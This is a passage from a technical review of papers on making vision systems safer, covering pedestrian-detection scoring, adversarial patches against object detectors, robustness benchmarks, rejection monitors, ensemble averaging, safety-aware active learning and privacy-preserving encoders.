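The 2 m is a safety margin, and the 4 m is the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. The third term is the braking distance, which is about 12 m at a speed (v) of 30 km/h, with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.3 and g for gravity. The last term is the distance the car covers in the 0.4 seconds (t) its computer needs, rounded up to 4 m. The total is 22 m. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the photographs, so 190 pixels became the cut-off for the foreground, which contained 348 of the 2,549 pedestrians.

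The paper also separates two kinds of false alarm. A badly placed box around a real person does little harm, but a "ghost detection", a box with nobody near it, could make a car brake for no reason. One version of the paper's score therefore sets the nine thresholds using only ghost detections. The average scores over 11 training runs for each of four detector designs were as follows (lower is better).

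| Design | Standard score | Foreground score | Foreground score, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The same design ranks first on every score, but the order of the others changes. FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last place to second, and MDLA-UP-34 falls from second place to last. With 11 runs per design, the margins of error for the top two designs overlap in the last column, so the difference between them there may be due to chance.

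Feifel and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest people in the foreground. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed somebody at the lowest threshold tested, but none missed more than one person in 348 (0.29%). All 11 versions of MDLA-UP-34 found everyone, despite the design's poor average. The detectors raised many false alarms at these thresholds, and even the one with the fewest produced 0.48 ghosts per image.

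A car sees a sequence of images, so software that tracks objects over time could discard some ghosts and recover some missed people. The paper leaves open how much this would help. *Towards safety aware pedestrian detection in autonomous systems*, a 2022 conference paper, gives evidence that tracking isn't a complete solution. It used the time left before a collision to identify dangerous misses, and found some even after tracking. Two networks with similar overall performance differed significantly in the number of critical situations.

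Feifel and colleagues expect that measuring distance directly would improve their categories, and using pixel height creates a problem with children. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 14 metres, so one standing 18 metres ahead would count as background. The foreground also excludes anyone mostly hidden behind a parked car, who may be about to step into the road.

### Patches that hide objects

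An adversarial patch is a picture that, when placed in a scene, makes a detector fail. Most early patches looked like garish noise, which a person would notice. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) asked whether a patch that looks like a flower would work as well. They also wanted the patch to hide nearby objects from the detector, whereas most earlier patches had to cover their target.

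The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used model from 2018, and the 45 test images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The measure was average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms and reaches 100% if it makes no mistakes. The results include average precision for single classes, such as people, and the mean over classes.

| Patch in the image | Mean over classes | People |
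|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% |
| Plain black square | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Conspicuous patch | 3.4% | 28.4% |
| Flower patches (range of six) | 3.8–4.4% | 32.0–46.0% |

Every patch sharply reduces the mean, but a plain black square, which isn't adversarial, reduces it nearly as much. Without that comparison, a reader would attribute to the patches' adversarial design a drop that almost any obstruction might cause. The mean is also unreliable with 45 images, because a class with only a few examples counts as much as the class for people.

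The figures for people are more informative. All the patches harmed detection more than the square did, but the flowers did less harm than the conspicuous patch, so looking natural made the attack somewhat weaker. The bicycle results are of no use because the detector scored only 2.2% on bicycles even without a patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues inserted the patches digitally and had full access to the detector's internals, so the experiment doesn't show what a printed flower would do on a street.

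Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested printed patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. The patches were less effective in brighter light and at greater distances. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. The team also confirmed that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against, and attributed this to the patches' statistical similarity to ordinary images.

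### Why a good score may not carry over

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | How often a chosen disturbance changes the answer | Rare failures, and other disturbances |
| Generated images | Which visual features cause errors | Anything the generator never learned to draw |
| Re-scored benchmark | Whether errors affect the people most at risk | Situations absent from the photographs |
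| Deliberate attack | How badly an opponent could make the system fail | How often it fails without an opponent |

A classifier can do well against random noise and still do badly against attacks. Suppose one in a billion small changes to a photograph would fool it. A test with random noise would almost certainly miss those changes, which hardly matters if the only threat is accidental noise. But an attacker who can calculate which changes lower the classifier's score may find one quickly. Siedel and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for one kind of robustness brought only limited improvement in the other.

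*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a much larger comparison, suggests the same for object detectors. It covers 61 detectors in 4,087 evaluations. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images also tended to do better on corrupted ones, but robustness to corruption didn't correlate with robustness to attack. The evidence is limited because the authors scored each detector by its worst result over all corruptions, and nearly all detectors failed on some kinds of fog and motion blur. The authors concede that such low scores hardly allow a conclusion. The attacks also made slight changes to whole images rather than using patches.

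Even the link between accuracy and corruption robustness may not hold for other kinds of models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the two were only weakly correlated for models that handle both images and text.

None of the four Vienna designs measures how often the system will fail in use, which a safety case needs to include. Testing with noise comes closest, but only if the noise resembles the disturbances the system will be exposed to. Siedel and colleagues made every disturbance within their limit equally likely, which is convenient for comparing classifiers but doesn't predict conditions in a factory.

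### Robustness testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely test vision systems on standard sets of corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses eight, including ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Le Coz and colleagues had taken their noise and blur from the ImageNet-C work. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists many variants of these sets for object detection, including some for infrared cameras and some for 3D object detectors. It excludes attacks as fundamentally different from image degradation.

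Newer models still fail these tests. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four detectors, including much later versions of YOLO, lost accuracy steadily as the corruption grew. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn images into numbers for other programs to use. Everyday edits such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness disturbed the models, which the team judged "generally non-robust". The models' robustness scores did predict how much the same disturbance would harm a later task, such as classification.

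Patches also remain effective. Zheng and colleagues ran 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Without defences, the average precision for people was about 31%, but it ranged from 5% to 65% across detectors, so a result for YOLOv3 alone is weak evidence about the others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a patch cut the mean average precision of the newer YOLOv9 to 7% on a standard set of pedestrian images. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers trained YOLOv10 to resist patches, but it recovered only part of its normal performance against patches made to beat the hardened version.

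## Experiments that test ways to reduce or catch errors

Four more of the Vienna papers propose remedies. Three compare results with and without the remedy, and the fourth describes a planned experiment. The drawbacks of each remedy matter as much as its benefits, and may include refused images, slower answers, extra labelling or lower accuracy.

### A monitor that refuses doubtful images

Most classifiers end in a function called softmax, which turns raw scores for the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability serves as the classifier's confidence. The simplest way to catch errors is to set a threshold, such as 80%, and reject any answer with lower confidence, so that a car can slow down or rely on another sensor. This is called selective classification, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) traces the idea to work from 1957.

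A threshold can't catch a mistake made with 99% confidence, and those mistakes are the most dangerous because the rest of the system will act on them. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, tried to catch them with a second network, the monitor, which screens each image before it reaches the classifier. The method has four steps:

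1. Train the classifier, but hold back 17–20% of the training images.
2. Run the classifier on those images and calculate its loss on each, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct class.
3. Label an image "risky" if the loss is above a limit t, and "safe" if it isn't.
4. Train the monitor to predict that label from the image alone.

A wrong answer always has p below 0.5, so its loss is always above 0.693. In theory t should be just below that value, but the monitor then learned poorly, apparently because it had too few risky examples. Scholz and colleagues chose 0.1 for one data set and 0.005 for the other. With t at 0.005, an image counts as risky whenever p is below 99.5%, so the monitor learns to refuse many images that the classifier would get right.

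The data were German traffic signs in 43 classes and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures, and the other columns are shares of all images.

| Data and method | Refused | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, no refusals | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Signs, monitor | 44.7% | 53.2% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
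| Signs, 80% threshold | 14.8% | 82.9% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Clothes, no refusals | 0% | 88.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Clothes, monitor | 37.1% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Clothes, 90% threshold | 29.0% | 69.0% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

The monitor does better than chance, since refusing 44.7% of the signs at random would have left 5.3% wrong. But on signs, the plain threshold did nearly as well with a third of the refusals. The classifier would have misclassified about half of the signs the threshold refused, compared with about one in six of those the monitor refused.

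The case for the monitor therefore depends on which errors it catches. It caught some at every level of confidence, while the threshold missed every error made with more than 80% confidence (90% for clothes). Scholz and colleagues show this in a graph but don't count the confident errors. Since both methods left about the same number of errors, the monitor must have missed some less confident errors that the threshold caught. An obvious next test would be to use both together.

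The monitor also refused some classes much more often than others. It refused every example of three rare kinds of traffic sign. It accepted only 111 of 1,000 coат images, and the classifier labeled 71% of those correctly, slightly below its 74% on all 1,000.

The abstract describes an improvement of "up to an order of magnitude", but the table shows reductions by factors of 4.5 and 5.7. The classifier was also easy to improve. Scholz and colleagues cite other work in which an enhanced version of the same small network had an error rate below 1% on these signs. That work balanced the classes and cleaned up the images, steps that Scholz and colleagues deliberately left out in order to study the monitor by itself. For a product, better training would have been the first thing to try.

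An error rate of 2.1% means a wrong answer for about one image in 47, which is far too many for a safety argument if the car acts on single images. Even with no errors on all 12,630 test images, an engineer could only claim with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one in 4,200, and only by assuming that the images were independent and resembled what the car will encounter. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would behave in snow.

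Scholz and colleagues chose a sensible measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) argues that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it discards, and that its ability to spot unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for this measure.

The plain threshold is still useful. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), large comparisons have repeatedly shown that simple confidence scores are hard to beat once a classifier is well trained, although uncertainty estimates can become much worse when the data change. Confident errors remain a problem. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tries to catch them, and still uses softmax confidence as its baseline. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models that uses a safety score for the latest output, a calibrated threshold and a chosen tolerance for errors.

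### How an ensemble combines its members

One way to make confidence a better guide to errors is to train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and average their outputs. The idea is that the networks will tend to disagree on difficult images, which lowers the combined confidence.

The networks' outputs can be averaged before softmax, as raw scores called logits, or after it, as probabilities. *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks* (Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. An invented example with two networks and two classes of road sign shows the difference.

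| | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "give way" | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 6 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Network B | 0 | 2 | 11.9% |
| Average of the probabilities | | | 55.8% |
| Average of the logits, then softmax | 3 | 1 | 88.1% |

Both methods choose "stop", but an 80% threshold would reject the first answer and accept the second, even though the networks disagree. A probability can't go above 1, which limits how far one network can shift the average, but logits have no such limit, so network A's large score dominates.

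Raising a model's confidence can improve its calibration when it is underconfident. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different random parts switched off and averages the results. Averaging probabilities gave underconfident predictions on CIFAR-10, and averaging logits instead cut the calibration error from 12.03% to 5.44%.

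Averaging logits had a drawback on noisy images. The team also tested a mixture that applies dropout to every member of an ensemble. On noisy MNIST digits that this mixture got wrong, its average confidence was 51.31% when averaging probabilities and 94.58% when averaging logits. With logits, a confidence threshold of 80% or 90% would let many of those errors through. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical uses, where separating right answers from wrong ones matters most.

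Calibration and separation are different goals. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

*Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Njieutcheu Tassi, 2024), a dissertation that builds on the workshop paper, describes the drawbacks more fully. These results come from averaging probabilities on CIFAR-10 with the larger of two network sizes.

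| Method | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence on noisy images | Confidence on unfamiliar objects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.0% | 95.9% | 64.4% | 88.3% | 0.06 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.8% | 82.7% | 39.2% | 35.7% | 1.33 s |
| Ensemble | 90.2% | 96.4% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 1.22 s |
| Mixture of both | 89.7% | 83.5% | 28.0% | 24.3% | 22.30 s |

The ensemble offers the best trade-off because it gains four points of accuracy and is much less confident about objects outside its training classes. The mixture separates right from wrong answers more sharply on noisy images, but its 22-second delay is long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel about 185 metres. Faster hardware would reduce the delay.

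However, the ensemble doesn't reliably lower confidence on unfamiliar objects. With the smaller networks, its confidence on these objects was 39.8%, slightly higher than the single network's 35.6%. On noisy MNIST digits, even the larger ensemble had an average confidence of 81%. Anyone using an ensemble as a safeguard would have to repeat these tests with their own network and data.

Logit and probability averaging may compare differently when some classes are rare. Traffic signs are very unbalanced, with some kinds almost ten times as common as others in the German set. In *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023) knew of no earlier systematic comparison of the two methods on balanced and unbalanced data.

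Ensembles are still used. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) lists them, along with networks that learn when to abstain, among the modern ways to let a model withhold a prediction.

### Choosing which images to label

Both remedies deal with errors after training. Active learning is meant to prevent them by selecting which images people should label, since labelling millions of driving scenes is slow and expensive. The usual methods select images on which the current model is uncertain, or images unlike those in its training data. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022) proposed also considering how dangerous a mistake would be, in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*. Huáscar Espinoza, one of the workshop's organisers, was a co-author.

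Their example is a classifier for traffic lights. The person labelling an image also rates how ambiguous it is, on a scale of five levels, and how serious an accident could follow from a wrong answer, from "negligible" to "fatal". The person then reports anything visible that might cause a mistake, such as bad weather or a dirty camera. Experts assign an exposure value to each of these factors in advance, and the score is:

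criticality = severity × sum of the exposure values of the visible factors

If fog had a value of 2, a dirty lens 1 and the accident a severity of 3, the criticality would be 9. Small models would learn to predict the human ratings and eventually replace the human rater. The system would then choose images by an average of criticality, ambiguity, uncertainty and unfamiliarity.

The formula has a gap. If the person sees nothing that could cause a mistake, the exposure is zero and so is the criticality, however deadly the mistake would be. A clear view of a red light at a pedestrian crossing would get zero. But the paper also points out that models can be confidently wrong, and a person can't always see why.

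They also proposed a safety-weighted accuracy, which weights each image from 1 to 4 according to its risk. If a classifier gets three low-risk images (weight 1) right and one high-risk image (weight 4) wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but its weighted accuracy is 3/7, or 43%. The measure would be useful even without active learning, for the same reason that Feifel and colleagues re-scored pedestrian detectors.

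The paper has no results, only a plan to compare six ways of choosing images, including at random. *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) reports an active-learning experiment that showed random choice can be hard to beat, but the experiment used everyday objects and did not include the safety score.

| Labelled images | Random | Most uncertain | Most unfamiliar |
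|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38.7% | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| 3,000 | 44.9% | 43.2% | 40.4% |
| 4,000 | 51.6% | 50.6% | 42.8% |

The figures are accuracy on ordinary images. Choosing uncertain images helped at first, but by 4,000 labels random choice was more accurate than both methods. On a separate set of deliberately confusing images, no method reached 12%. The experiment used only one random ordering of the images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, two of the four parts of the 2022 proposal gave little or no benefit here, so the proposal depends more on the two untested parts.

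The 2023 paper was mainly about finding confident errors by flagging unfamiliar images on which the model was still confident. Among the settings compared, the most permissive flagged 122 of the 759 confusing images.

### Encoders that hide private details

The last remedy deals with a harm that can happen even when the classifier is right. A phone that sends a picture of a face to a company's server for analysis also sends whatever else the picture reveals. In *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2022) wanted the server to be able to answer only one question about a picture. All seven authors worked at Deeping Source, a company in Seoul.

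The phone runs an encoder, a network that turns the photograph into another image. A filter then removes almost all of the fine detail from that image and leaves only broad patches of colour. During training, one network tries to do the useful task from the result, such as telling whether someone is smiling, while an opponent tries to work out a private attribute. The encoder learns to help the first and frustrate the second, by minimising:

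encoder loss = loss on the useful task − opponent's loss

The filter lets very little information through, so the encoder has to use that limited capacity for the useful task. After training, Jeong and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new attacker against it. They compared the method with each of its two halves alone and with DISCO, an earlier encoder that removes selected features. The first row gives the useful task's accuracy on original photographs and the accuracy of an attacker who only guesses.

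| Method | FairFace: gender (useful) | FairFace: race (private) | CelebA: smiling (useful) | CelebA: gender (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.2% | 19.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |
| Filter only | 64.8% | 31.9% | 63.7% | 76.5% |
| Encoder only | 86.4% | 51.5% | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| DISCO | 81.5% | 19.0% | 91.0% | 61.2% |
| Encoder and filter | 89.7% | 23.6% | 93.3% | 61.6% |

The combination lowers accuracy by half a percentage point on FairFace and by almost nothing on CelebA. Neither part does nearly as well alone. DISCO leaks slightly less on both face datasets and on CIFAR-10, but it is less accurate at the useful task. Jeong and colleagues rank the methods by the difference between the two accuracies, which puts theirs first. This ranking gives a point of privacy the same weight as a point of accuracy, though the people in the photographs might weigh them differently.

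In a second attack, Jeong and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the original faces from the encoded images, then asked 30 people in Seoul to judge the gender of the rebuilt faces. The participants were right more than 90% of the time for DISCO, so its output must still have contained information about gender, although the first attacker had been right only 61.2% of the time. For the new method, the participants were right 45.8% of the time and answered "cannot judge" another 7% of the time, which is about what guessing would produce.

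This is good evidence against DISCO and weaker evidence for its replacement, because a better attack may succeed where another failed, as happened here. The test was fairly demanding, since the attackers could train on the same data as the encoder, which the paper calls unrealistically generous. But the user study covered only 30 faces and one private attribute, and an encoder trained to hide gender may not hide age.

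Researchers are still working on the approach. In *Frequency domain Manipulation for Face Obfuscation*, Kim (2026) adjusts different bands of detail by different amounts instead of removing all detail above a limit, and reports better resistance to attacks that rebuild the face.
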